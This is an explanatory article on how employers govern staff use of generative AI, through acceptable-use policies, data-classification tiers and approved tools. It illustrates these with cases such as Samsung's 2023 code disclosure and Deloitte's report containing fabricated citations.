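# How Organisations Govern Employees' Use of Generative AI: Acceptable-Use Policies, Data Classification and Training

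## Why employers make rules for generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Soon after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, office workers began using such tools to draft emails, summarise meetings and repair code, often before their employers had decided whether to allow it. Companies and public bodies have since written internal rules on which tools staff may use, what information they may enter, which tasks are prohibited, and what they must do before getting an account.

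Most of these rules address problems that can arise between an employee sending a prompt and using the answer. A prompt is everything a user sends to the system, including pasted text and attached files.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose an analyst pastes a draft supply contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The whole contract goes to servers controlled by the chatbot's vendor, an outside company. This is a disclosure even if nobody there reads the contract, and the contract may well forbid her employer to show it to outsiders.

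A chatbot may receive more information than an employee types. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers the consumer version of its chatbot, lists uploaded files, shared screens, browser pages and information from connected apps among the data the company collects. In a business account, the software can fetch material on its own. *The life of a prompt* (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024) describes how Google's assistant for offices brings in relevant information from a company's files and emails.

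The type of account determines what the vendor may then do with the contract. A consumer account, free or paid, is a personal account under the vendor's terms for individuals. An enterprise account is covered by an agreement between the vendor and the employer, with its own terms on training, retention and access. Both can use the same model, and the analyst may see little difference on her screen.

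Individual and business accounts differ most in training, the process that fits a model to data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on what individuals enter unless they opt out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations. It does not train on business customers' data by default. Employers fear that a model trained on a trade secret will reproduce part of it for an outsider.

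Storage is a separate risk that opting out of training does not remove. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep consumer chats, including those that users had deleted. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It never applied to ChatGPT Enterprise, but it did apply to ChatGPT Team, an OpenAI business product that protected employers' data from being used for training.

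People may also read the stored text. Google has human reviewers look at a subset of consumer chats, keeps the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deletes their history, and asks users not to enter confidential information. Stored text can also be exposed by accident. ITPro's *Apple staff restricted from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot* reports that OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that a bug in ChatGPT had leaked user data.

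The summary that comes back may leave out a termination clause or describe one that the contract does not contain. Google warns that its chatbot can present false information as fact, and advises against relying on it for legal, financial or other professional help. Once the analyst forwards the summary under her own name, her employer has to deal with the mistake. An output may also copy protected text, images or code. Google leaves that risk with users, telling them to generate only content they have the rights to. If the analyst had uploaded job applications and asked for a ranking, the result might have disadvantaged one group of applicants without any visible sign of it.

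An enterprise contract addresses many of the risks of sending data to an AI provider, but it does not ensure that the output is true, lawful or fair. Even an employer with the best available account therefore needs rules about who checks the output and what staff may use it for.

### From email rules to acceptable-use policies

Employers usually put such rules in an acceptable-use policy, an internal document that sets out what staff may and may not do with a technology and what happens if they break the rules. Employers began writing these policies when they gave staff email and web access. A typical early policy limited private use, banned offensive or illegal material, restricted software installation, warned against sending confidential documents outside the organisation, and told staff that the employer might monitor traffic.

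Older acceptable-use policies assumed that employees would recognise misuse. An employee who spent the afternoon on a gambling site, or emailed a customer list to a competitor, knew what she was doing. An analyst who pastes a contract into a chatbot is doing her job. She has not chosen to send it to anyone, and probably thinks of the chatbot as a tool, much like a spell-checker. Because the chatbot runs in a browser, a ban on installing software does not cover it. The older policies also did not cover the text a chatbot produces, because email systems only deliver messages and do not write them.

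Some industries had stricter rules to build on, such as banking, where firms must control the channels through which staff discuss business. Finextra, a financial technology news site, mentioned JPMorgan Chase's early curb on ChatGPT alongside the heavy fines that the bank and several rivals had incurred because employees used WhatsApp with clients. In both cases, staff had moved work onto a convenient outside service that their bank did not control.

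Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work outside the organisation's approved systems and processes. It is a form of shadow IT, an older term for any technology that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes shadow IT as old, persistently underestimated and mostly well-intentioned, since people adopt tools to get their work done. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traced the problem to security policies that fail to meet business needs and to staff who adopt services faster than employers can assess them. The agency advised organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, because they cannot block every tool.

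That advice matters for policy because employees will still want to use generative AI if a rule forbids it without offering an alternative. An employee who wants a summary of her contract will probably use a consumer account, whose terms protect her employer least. Many large companies still tried bans in 2023.

### The restrictions of 2023

By January 2023, Amazon was warning employees not to upload confidential information to chatbots. In February, news outlets reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had restricted employees' use of ChatGPT. Estrada (2023), in *A major bank has banned ChatGPT*, cited a Telegraph report that the restriction was part of the bank's standard controls on third-party software and that no particular event had prompted it. The bank declined to comment, but CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT* confirmed the restriction through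 its own source.

Samsung Electronics went the other way at first. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the entry for the case (incident 768) records that Samsung reportedly allowed ChatGPT on 11 March 2023, and that on 30 March Economist Korea, a South Korean business magazine, reported at least three disclosures. All three came from the semiconductor business. CIO Dive, summarising the Korean report, lists them:

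- One employee entered faulty source code from a program that downloads data from a facility measurement database, and asked for a fix.
- Another entered code for identifying defective equipment, and asked for an optimised version.
- A third recorded a company meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text, and asked for minutes.

Samsung immediately capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, according to the same report. That is about a thousand characters of code, enough for a question but not for a file or a meeting transcript. On 28 April the company sent a memo to its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and appliances. The memo, quoted by Jo (2023) in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, contained a temporary ban on generative AI on company PCs from 1 May and a request to keep company information out of chatbots on personal devices. Staff who ignored the security guideline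 risked "disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment".

The case has become the standard cautionary tale, but people often retell it loosely. The disclosures happened in the chip division, while the memo went to the consumer-devices division. Reports differ on how the chip division responded. Jo writes that it told staff at once to stop using generative AI for work, whereas *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) cites company officials who described sharp limits but not a complete ban. The details of the three prompts trace back to one Korean publication. Samsung acknowledged a disclosure in a memo to staff but gave no specifics, as *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) noted. The word "leak" may also be too strong, since Jo found it unclear whether the material had reached any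 other ChatGPT user. The reports do establish that confidential code and minutes went to an outside vendor that could, under its consumer terms, keep them and train on them, which was serious in itself for a chip maker.

Apple followed in May. *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on an internal document and unnamed sources, that Apple had restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT and asked staff not to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. Apple did not respond to Gordon's request for comment. Besides secrecy, Apple had a competitive motive, since it was developing similar technology, as *Apple restricts use of OpenAI's ChatGPT for employees* (Inquirer Technology, 2023) pointed out.

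By then, Bank of America, Citigroup, the chip maker SK hynix and the steelmaker Posco also had bans or restrictions. Goldman Sachs kept its employees off ChatGPT, while its developers used generative AI to write and test code. In a later survey by Cisco, which sells network security products, 27 per cent of organisations said they had at least temporarily banned public generative AI tools, OODA Loop reported.

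Nearly all of these measures dealt with what employees put into prompts, and inaccurate answers got less attention. Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, cite a McKinsey survey from this early period in which 21 per cent of companies had a formal policy on generative AI and only 32 per cent were doing anything about inaccuracy, the risk that respondents named most often.

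### From bans to approved tools

Samsung said from the start that its ban was temporary and promised its own tools for translation, summaries and coding. Vendors also removed one of the main objections, that employees' chats could be used to train models. In late April 2023 OpenAI introduced a setting that let users keep their chats out of training, and announced that business subscribers' chats would be excluded by default.

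JPMorgan's reversal shows most clearly what had changed. In the summer of 2024 the bank released LLM Suite, an internal portal that gives staff access to language models from outside suppliers. The first came from OpenAI, whose chatbot the bank had restricted the year before. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, said in NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant* that the bank had restricted the chatbot because it regarded its data as a competitive advantage and did not want a vendor to train on it. The portal let the bank use the model while protecting its data. More than 60,000 employees had access by August 2024, and the platform went from zero to 200,000 users within eight months, according to JPMorganChase (2025). The bank remained more cautious about uses that involve individual customers directly, because a chatbot might give them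 bad information even when it runs through a secure portal.

MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026) relays a Macworld report that Apple also built an internal ChatGPT-like assistant and gave it to employees in November 2025. The assistant runs only models that Apple has approved, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on the employee's machine or on private servers. The report includes no public confirmation from Apple, so these details come from Macworld's sources.

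Samsung took longest to let outside tools back in. It developed its own model, Gauss, and restricted external services for about three years. In April and May 2026 it tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees, and Digital Today reported that it would open them only to staff who had completed security training. The consumer-devices division got all three on 12 June 2026. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) noted that the chip division, where the trouble had begun, still had no date for access. On 21 June OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced ChatGPT Enterprise for all Samsung employees in Korea, which appears to include the chip engineers.

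All three companies now allow generative AI, but only through an approved route to the model, and Samsung also requires training before access. Management at none of the three concluded that the original worry had been foolish.

### Who writes the rules

No single department has all the knowledge needed to set rules for generative AI. Security staff assess where the data goes and which tools to block. Lawyers negotiate the vendor's terms and judge the copyright and liability risks, while privacy officers deal with personal data. Human resources makes the rules enforceable through training records and disciplinary steps. Many organisations bring these people together in an AI committee, which decides cases the written rules do not settle.

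Employers differ in how they balance controlling generative AI with encouraging its use. At Samsung, a monthly security council handles important security policies, with the chief information security officer as its administrative secretary, according to the company's *Security* page. Digital Today reported that Samsung affiliates are also to set up dedicated AI units for strategy, data and model operations, and developing AI talent. At JPMorgan, the memo introducing LLM Suite to the asset and wealth management business was signed by that division's head and chief information officer, and by Heitsenrether for the whole firm, according to FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst*. A security council will tend to see a chatbot as a channel to control, while a business head who signs the launch memo also wants people to use it.

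Outsiders can rarely read the rules themselves. Jiao and colleagues collected guidelines and policy statements from 160 companies in fourteen sectors. When a company had published nothing formal, they accepted website statements or press interviews with its leaders. Their entries for Apple and JPMorgan are documents about the 2023 restrictions. They left out companies with no stated position, so their collection does not show how many employers have no rules.

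When an employer has a full set of rules, the acceptable-use policy is the part every employee sees. The employer usually also sorts data by sensitivity, specifies which tools may receive each tier, and sets the steps and training employees must complete to get access. New tools and new uses go through a review. Software enforces the rules where it can, and increasingly has to cover AI agents, which act in other programs by reading mail, editing files or running code. Some of these measures are legally required, notably under the EU's AI Act. Some follow voluntary frameworks, chiefly the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. Having rules does not ensure that employees follow them, and survey estimates of shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, vary widely.

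## What an acceptable-use policy says

Law firms, vendors and regulators publish model policies on generative AI, and a few organisations publish the policies they apply. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy (with Acknowledgment)* (2023), by O'Keefe, Young and Morris of the law firm Proskauer Rose, is a template with drafting notes for private American employers. Zywave, which sells software to insurance brokers, offers a shorter template, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage*. The security company Sophos based its *Generative AI use policy guidelines* on the rules it wrote for its own staff.

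In March 2025, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), issued a checklist for employers. It says internal rules should cover permitted uses, personal data, lawful and ethical use, data security, and the consequences of violations (PCPD media statement, 2025). *PCPD's Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees* (Wong, 2025) reports the results of the regulator's compliance checks that year. Of 24 organisations that handled personal data through AI, 18 trained their staff in AI but only 15 had a policy on it, so at least three trained staff without one.

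Policies in force include the US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) and the British Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, last updated in April 2026. Agile Lab, an engineering consultancy whose staff work on clients' software, has a *Responsible AI Usage Policy*.

### Scope

A policy first has to define whom it binds. O'Keefe and colleagues include employees, contractors and outside vendors, wherever they work and whether they use company equipment or their own phones. British councils include more people. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), for example, also binds volunteers and elected members. Socitm, a British association for public-sector IT, provides a template in its *Policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence* that covers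 personal devices used for work. Socitm wants the stricter rule to apply when two policies conflict.

Policies are this broad because a contract pasted into a chatbot on a home laptop reaches the same vendor as one pasted at the office. DWP's policy is narrower, applying only to employees and contractors who use the department's equipment or licensed software. An official who uses her own phone to ask a chatbot about a claimant falls outside that wording, though the department's other rules on personal data presumably still apply.

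It is harder to define the technology a policy covers than to list the people. DWP's definition includes any software that uses AI in its processing, which, read literally, covers spam filters. The template by O'Keefe and colleagues covers software that can "independently change its own analytical methods". A chatbot's model does not normally do that between releases, so a literal reader could argue that the policy excludes ChatGPT, which the template gives as an example of generative AI. The lawyers' remedy is to have staff refer doubtful cases to a named person.

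AI features inside other software cause more trouble, because an employee may not notice when a familiar program adds a button that summarises text. Sophos notes that generative AI can be a feature of another application, and leaves employers to decide whether to cover it. The US Department of the Interior bases its rules for such features on where the text goes. A "work" mode that combines prompts with an employee's email and files must be authorised before it handles sensitive data. A "web" mode that sends the prompt to the internet to run a search may not handle such data at all.

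The scope clause in the Zywave template covers third-party and publicly available tools but excludes any tool the employer has formally approved. The template later allows employees to use only approved tools. Read literally, the duties to check output and attend training therefore apply only to tools that employees may not use. Employers presumably don't intend this, and anyone copying the template would do well to remove the exclusion.

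### Approved tools

The standard clause limits staff to a list of tools and makes them ask before using anything else. It is aimed at work done through consumer accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues break the list down by department and job. Their default wording also requires employees to request access to a listed tool and state what they want it for, but they offer a looser alternative without this step. An unlisted tool needs a manager's written consent. Sophos describes a stricter policy that prohibits every use outside a standard set unless somebody approves an exception, and warns that the set then needs regular updating.

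The public bodies' policies are looser than the templates. The US Department of the Interior lets staff use public chatbots, including through personal accounts, for material that is not sensitive, but recommends its own approved tools. DWP allows any online AI tool that staff can reach from its devices, provided the work requires it, and staff can ask for a blocked site to be opened. The policy bars only one tool by name, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In practice, the department's web filter largely determines which tools staff can use, much as an approved list would. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that at Australia's Department of Finance, the classification of the data determines which tool an employee may use, whatever the task.

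Agile Lab permits paid personal subscriptions until it has a company-wide enterprise system. Users must switch off training and retention, get approval from the IT department, and keep client data and proprietary code out of the tools. A table lists each product's terms as the company understood them. It bars employees from entering any company information into ChatGPT's free version, but a note beneath it allows free versions for any work that involves nothing sensitive. The two rules therefore conflict over something like a harmless internal memo. The table also goes out of date whenever a vendor changes its terms.

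### Permitted and forbidden tasks

Almost all policies permit drafting, editing, summarising and brainstorming, and often research and simple coding. Sophos's guide even suggests using personal accounts to check facts, as one might use a search engine. This is odd because the guide also lists invented answers among the risks, though it requires users to verify the output before relying on it.

The important prohibitions concern decisions about people, where a biased ranking can look neutral. O'Keefe and colleagues require written consent from human resources before anyone uses AI in a personnel decision. Their drafting note cites a New York City law that forbids certain automated hiring tools unless they have had a bias audit within the past year. Zywave bans AI from performance reviews and tells employees not to rely solely on it for hiring, promotion, pay or dismissal. Sophos proposes a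 broader default ban on any use whose output could affect a person's rights or obligations. DWP bans none of these uses outright, but staff must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to individuals, when they will use AI output in a way that affects people.

The word "solely" greatly narrows these clauses. A manager who glances at a chatbot's ranking of forty applicants, agrees with it and signs the shortlist has not formally relied solely on the machine. O'Keefe and colleagues create a similar difficulty when they forbid reliance on AI for "important inquiries" but recommend it for sorting, ranking and evaluating large quantities of documents, which lawyers do mainly when the inquiry is important.

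### Checking the output

Nearly every text makes the employee responsible for errors in what the tool produces. The PCPD wants employers to stress that staff must verify accuracy, for example by proofreading and fact-checking. Zywave asks staff to review output for accuracy, appropriateness and compliance before using it. DWP staff must check for misinformation and bias "to the best of their ability". The US Department of the Interior gives more practical help, advising users to supply enough context, ask the model for the references it used, and validate answers against independent sources. In GitLab's *AI in Developer Experience*, all code goes through the company's standard review, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Most of the other clauses don't specify how thorough the check must be, whether a second person does it, or whether anyone records it.

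An Australian case shows how little such a duty can achieve. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist relayed an academic's complaint about the references. The complaint appears in correspondence the department released under freedom-of-information law. The report cited two books that their supposed author confirmed did not exist, and a journal article that also appeared to be invented. It gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the complaint, cited it for a point the article did not make. Paoli (2025) also reported a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

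The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. The firm confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive later confirmed a refund of over A$97,000, just over a fifth of the contract. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, which may be true because most of a review of an IT system does not rest on law-journal footnotes. The department wrote that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the whole review.

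Acceptable-use policies ordinarily permit summarising and formatting, and a reviewer who concentrates on the important parts will skip the footnotes. Proofreading is also unlikely to catch a false reference, because a non-existent book by a real scholar in her own field looks right until somebody looks up the title. Asking the model for its references likewise helps only if the user opens them. An accounting professor told CFO Dive that firms must review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it, although an intern who cites a book has usually at least found it in a catalogue.

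After the Australian case, Fortune (2025) reported in November that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, allegedly contained fabricated research too.

Checking a chatbot's answers also takes up time that the tool is meant to save. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, held focus groups with 30 American technology workers. A content manager told them that a chatbot's fluent answers make errors harder to spot. A communications worker at a company of fewer than 50 people was grateful for its quality-control team, because not everybody has time to check. Answers still need checking when a model is connected to a company's documents. In a review of research on the risks to organisations, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, noted that models which retrieve documents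 before answering still produced plausible falsehoods. A clause that requires review but allows no time for it mostly determines who is blamed for errors.

### Disclosure

Disclosure clauses protect readers who would judge a text differently if they knew a machine had written it, including clients who think they are paying for human expertise. Some laws require disclosure, but employers' rules often go further. O'Keefe and colleagues require a manager's approval and a disclaimer before anyone publishes or distributes content that AI generated in whole or in part, which, read literally, includes a client email with one AI-written sentence.

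The US Department of the Interior asks staff to cite the tool and the date on official content that AI generated or "significantly influenced", including papers for internal deliberation. Each user has to decide whether the influence was significant. The department also warns that the public may be able to obtain prompts through freedom-of-information requests, and advises staff to keep records of official use.

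DWP's rules on declaring AI use are stricter for suppliers than for its own staff. Employees must declare it if somebody asks, for example in a freedom-of-information request, but a claimant who receives a letter from the department has no particular reason to ask. Suppliers must declare it unprompted, name the tools and provide evidence of how they arrived at the output.

Disclosure at Agile Lab is mainly internal, with engineers noting in their documentation when AI wrote a major section. The company follows its own rule by disclosing at the end of the policy that AI helped draft it. It follows its rule on verifying facts less well. The policy supports a warning about over-reliance with two 2023 studies, one credited to Stanford University and the other to the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, but gives no author or title for either.

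Breaches are hard to find. Kaffee and colleagues count undisclosed AI text among the problems that can make a policy unenforceable, because no method reliably detects it. Deloitte acknowledged to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that its staff had not followed an internal rule on telling clients about AI. That breach came to light because the invented footnotes were discovered.

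### Ownership and copyright

Employers worry that AI output may copy someone else's work and that they may not legally own it. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a manager's approval before publication to guard against copying, and add that entering licensed material into a tool could breach the licence. Agile Lab tells engineers to treat AI output like third-party code and to check its originality and licence. Zywave requires employees to obey copyright law but does not explain how to recognise a copied passage that the tool has not marked.

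The templates cover ownership only briefly. Sophos notes that it is uncertain whether AI output qualifies for legal protection, and advises companies to identify AI-made material clearly. Its default prohibitions include building such output into the company's own technology. Neither O'Keefe and colleagues nor Zywave include a clause on who owns the output. Employment contracts usually give the employer whatever rights the employee acquires in her work, but that does not help if the law recognises no rights in the output.

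### Reporting and sanctions

An employee who pastes the wrong file into a chatbot needs to report it quickly, while the employer can still ask the vendor to delete it. The PCPD therefore wants staff to report unauthorised input of personal data, along with data breaches, abnormal results and output that may break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and expect an immediate report whenever a tool produces something erroneous or incomplete. These tools make small mistakes every day, so staff who followed that rule would overwhelm the person receiving the reports. In practice, they will decide for themselves which errors matter.

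The threat of punishment can discourage employees from reporting incidents that their employer needs to know about. The templates from O'Keefe and colleagues and from Zywave both include the usual threat of discipline "up to and including" dismissal, and neither separates an honest mistake from a deliberate leak. Zywave's template bars retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, but does not make clear whether this protects employees who report their own violations. At DWP, staff who fail to report a security incident, even an accidental one, can be disciplined and in the worst cases dismissed. This gives them a reason to own up, though the policy offers no leniency to those who do.

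Employers also want proof that an employee knew the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues end with a signature page and prefer ink signatures, since an employer may struggle to authenticate an electronic one in court. The US Department of the Interior's policy has neither a signature page nor a stated penalty, and relies on the department's existing rules for computer users.

### What larger collections of policies show

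Template policies show what lawyers and vendors recommend, which may not be what companies adopt. *IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt to collect company documents, a dataset of 160 texts totalling 104,565 words, or about 650 words each. The researchers looked for leading companies across regions and industries, and replaced each one that had no statement on generative AI with a similar company that did.

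They then used software to remove common words, reduce the rest to their roots, and give each term a weight that rises with its frequency in one document and falls with its frequency across the collection. They compared these weights to score the similarity between sectors. Information technology, publishing and pharmaceutical research scored between 0.60 and 0.71 with one another, while translation and construction scored only 0.26.

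These scores measure shared vocabulary, which is weak evidence of shared rules. The researchers removed a standard list of common words that includes "not", so the software can't distinguish a sentence permitting staff to upload client data from one forbidding it. The choice of documents is a bigger problem. The collection includes some workplace rules, but also AstraZeneca's ethical principles for data and AI, a chip-equipment maker's interim financial report, an article on getting ChatGPT approved as a medical device, and a page about a lock maker's system for stopping people from slipping through doors behind others. The entry for the Japanese bank Mizuho is a report that it allowed 45,000 employees to use generative AI. The collection shows how companies talk about AI in public but is poor evidence of what they tell their staff.

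Kaffee and colleagues read a smaller set of policies more closely, to see what legislators, particularly those behind the EU's AI Act, could learn from rules that organisations had written for themselves. They took the published AI policies of ten European news organisations and, by their count, ten universities, grouped the contents into suggested uses, warnings and requirements, and kept the categories that at least two organisations in the same field mentioned. The organisations often addressed AI literacy, disclosure and environmental impact, which the researchers considered underdeveloped in international legislation. The Proskauer and Zywave templates do not mention environmental impact, so newsrooms and universities may not be typical employers. The study also misses any unpublished policies, and 17 of the 27 universities the researchers looked at had published no policy.

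The study's case for learning from these policies rests partly on describing them as "practically tested". But it coded what the policies contained and did not measure whether journalists or students behaved differently because of them. Legislators can take from it a list of subjects that organisations found they had to address, but not evidence of how well the organisations did so.

### Why policies date

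Díaz and colleagues published their focus groups in December 2025, but the sessions took place in October and November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Some participants already found their guidance obsolete. Policy analysts who dealt with fraud said the old advice for spotting scammers, to look for typing errors or delayed replies, no longer worked against fluent AI text. One analyst had left a job because AI-generated identity documents were arriving faster than the company could adapt. An engineer at a consulting firm thought detailed guidelines were becoming harder to write as colleagues used AI for more kinds of work.

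The study's questions were mainly about "humanlike" AI, and much of the missing guidance was about designing or evaluating products, so the study is only indirectly relevant to acceptable-use policies. It also used a small sample from the technology industry and is three years old. But it shows how quickly advice failed when it depended on the faults of a particular generation of software.

Workplace policies also depend on such details. Both O'Keefe and colleagues and Sophos use Bard as an example of a chatbot, a name that Google dropped in early 2024. The template also quotes OpenAI's terms of the time on using customers' content to improve its services. More seriously, a clause requiring staff to review output before using it works only if they have a chance to do so, and an AI agent that sends an email itself may not give them one.

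Employers set review dates for their policies. Agile Lab reviews its policy every six months, and City of Edinburgh Council reviews its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (2026) every year. Australia's Department of Finance produced two versions of its staff guidance, in March and April 2026, according to IDM. Socitm has rewritten the template it first published in 2023 but tells councils that policies based on the original remain acceptable. Sophos warns that a neglected policy may become irrelevant.

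Employers can avoid some of the work of revising a policy. The US Department of the Interior bases its main rule on whether a tool operates inside an approved boundary, which still makes sense when the products change. O'Keefe and colleagues keep the list of approved tools in a separate document, so an employer can add or remove a chatbot without reissuing the policy everyone has signed.

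## Which data may go into which tool

Employers rarely approve a generative AI tool for every kind of data. They may let staff use a chatbot to tidy an agenda but not to work on a medical record. Most employers set these rules through data classification. They sort information into tiers by the harm its disclosure would do, then decide which tools may receive each tier.

### How the tiers work

Schemes usually have three to five tiers. A common version has four:

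- Public information is anything the organisation has published or would happily publish, such as the text of a product page.
- Internal information is everyday working material, such as procedures and meeting agendas. A leak would be awkward but would do little damage.
- Confidential information would hurt the organisation, a client or an individual if outsiders saw it. Contracts, customer lists and personnel files usually belong here.
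- Restricted information could do severe or lasting harm, or put the organisation in breach of the law. Examples are health records, passwords and plans for an unannounced merger.

Three-tier schemes usually merge confidential and restricted. Governments tend to add tiers at the top for national secrets.

A data tier depends on the harm that disclosure would cause, which has little to do with how important the data is. An annual report matters a great deal but is public, while a password is restricted even though it is only a string of characters. The tier can also change suddenly. Quarterly results are restricted until the company announces them, and then they become public. The harm doesn't always fall on the employer. If a payroll file leaks, the staff listed in it suffer most.

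In most schemes the department responsible for a type of information, often called the data owner, decides its tier. Human resources does this for personnel files and finance for forecasts. The IT department runs the systems but seldom knows how much harm a leak would do. Whoever writes a new document applies the tier, sometimes as a sensitivity label that software can read. A client's contract may set a minimum level of protection for material the client supplies.

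Much material has no label, including old files, forwarded emails and anything an employee types straight into a chat box. Employers therefore set a default tier. Internal is the practical choice, though it classifies some sensitive files too low. Confidential is more cautious, but staff who find half their ordinary work blocked will soon ignore the labels. Either default needs two more rules. A document takes the tier of its most sensitive content, and an employee in doubt uses the higher tier until the document's owner decides.

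Some employers list what staff may not enter instead of using tiers. The Sophos guidelines suggest prohibiting unapproved uses that need confidential information, personal data, proprietary code, login credentials, details of customers or employees, or anything that identifies the organisation. A list requires less judgement from staff. But Sophos applies the same prohibition to every tool, so a company that followed it literally would need an exception to enter a letter bearing its own name, even into a secure enterprise account it had paid for.

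### The grid

A grid avoids that problem by setting the data tiers against the types of tool. Details vary, but a typical one looks like this:

| | Consumer account | Enterprise account | Enterprise account, no retention | Model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Internal** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Confidential** | No | Approved uses only | Approved uses only | Yes, for staff entitled to see it |
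| **Restricted** | No | No | Case by case | Case by case |

Public information can go into any tool because the vendor could already read it on a website. Employees still have to be careful about what counts as public, since a paywalled industry report belongs to its publisher and the employer's subscription may not allow staff to copy it into other software.

Data classified above public stays out of consumer accounts, mainly because the employer is not a party to the terms. The employer cannot see the chats, export them or have them deleted, and an employee who resigns keeps them. In business workspaces, the employer controls the chats. When a company removes someone from ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, OpenAI keeps that person's chats and files for as long as the workspace's retention policy specifies.

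The protections of an enterprise contract are usually enough for internal material. Confidential material needs a further check, because a contract with the vendor does not release the employer from its promises to others, such as a supplier that has forbidden disclosure to third parties. Personal data also brings legal duties. Restricted material stays out of the tools because the vendor still holds a copy for some time, and some of its staff may be able to read it.

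With no retention, the vendor processes the prompt and returns the answer without storing either, so there is no copy for anyone to steal, demand or read later. But the text still travels to the vendor's computers, so an employer bound by a strict confidentiality clause may be no better off legally.

In-house models remove most of the vendor risk. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) describes one at Argonne National Laboratory, an American government research centre. In January 2024 the laboratory gave its staff a chatbot called Argo, which ran on a private instance of an OpenAI model. Argo did not save prompts or answers and did not share them with OpenAI or anyone else. Staff needed a laboratory login, and a secure connection if they were off site. The laboratory recorded who used the tool, when, and how long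 the prompts and answers were, but not what they contained.

Such a system has drawbacks. Argo ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo during the study, and staff got the stronger GPT-4 Turbo only afterwards. An in-house tool can also expose data to colleagues, even if no vendor sees it. If it searches a shared drive, its answer to one employee may include another's personnel record. Restricted data therefore needs individual approval even in the last column.

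### Two published thresholds

Australia's government is less strict than this grid. In October 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) replaced its interim advice on public chatbots with new guidance for federal staff. The law firm Mallesons' note *Not sensitive?* describes the change as a move from caution to a risk-based approach. *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, from the Digital Transformation Agency, lets staff enter information classed as OFFICIAL, the tier for routine government business, if their own agency allows it. They may not enter information classed as OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above, personal information, or other people's copyright material.

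OFFICIAL information is mostly unpublished, so it corresponds roughly to the internal tier, which the typical grid keeps out of consumer accounts. The agency also tells staff to assume that anything they enter could become public. Together, the two rules mean the government has accepted that routine business may be exposed in return for letting staff use the tools. A company with competitors might reasonably decide not to accept that risk.

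Australia's Department of Finance specifies which data staff may enter into each AI tool, according to IDM's account of documents released under freedom-of-information law. Staff may use Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only for unofficial and non-sensitive official information. With the full Copilot licence, staff may not enter personal, sensitive or classified information in web mode, but they may use sensitive and protected information in work mode if they register the use. The department explains that Copilot operates within its own protected network.

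Three of the four options therefore have nearly the same limit, although two of them are Microsoft business products. Finance judges a tool by where it processes the data, and a business contract alone is not enough. Before entering personal information, even into a permitted tool, staff must complete a privacy assessment, consult the privacy team, and confirm that the people concerned were told that Finance may use AI on their information.

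Harvard University set a lower limit than the Australian government. It classifies data from Level 1, which is public information, to Level 5. Its first guidelines on generative AI, issued in July 2023, barred data at Level 2 or above from publicly available tools. Level 2 is low-risk information that the university does not publish. Harvard then built the AI Sandbox, its own access point to several vendors' models, and allowed data up to Level 3 there.

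### What the vendors promise

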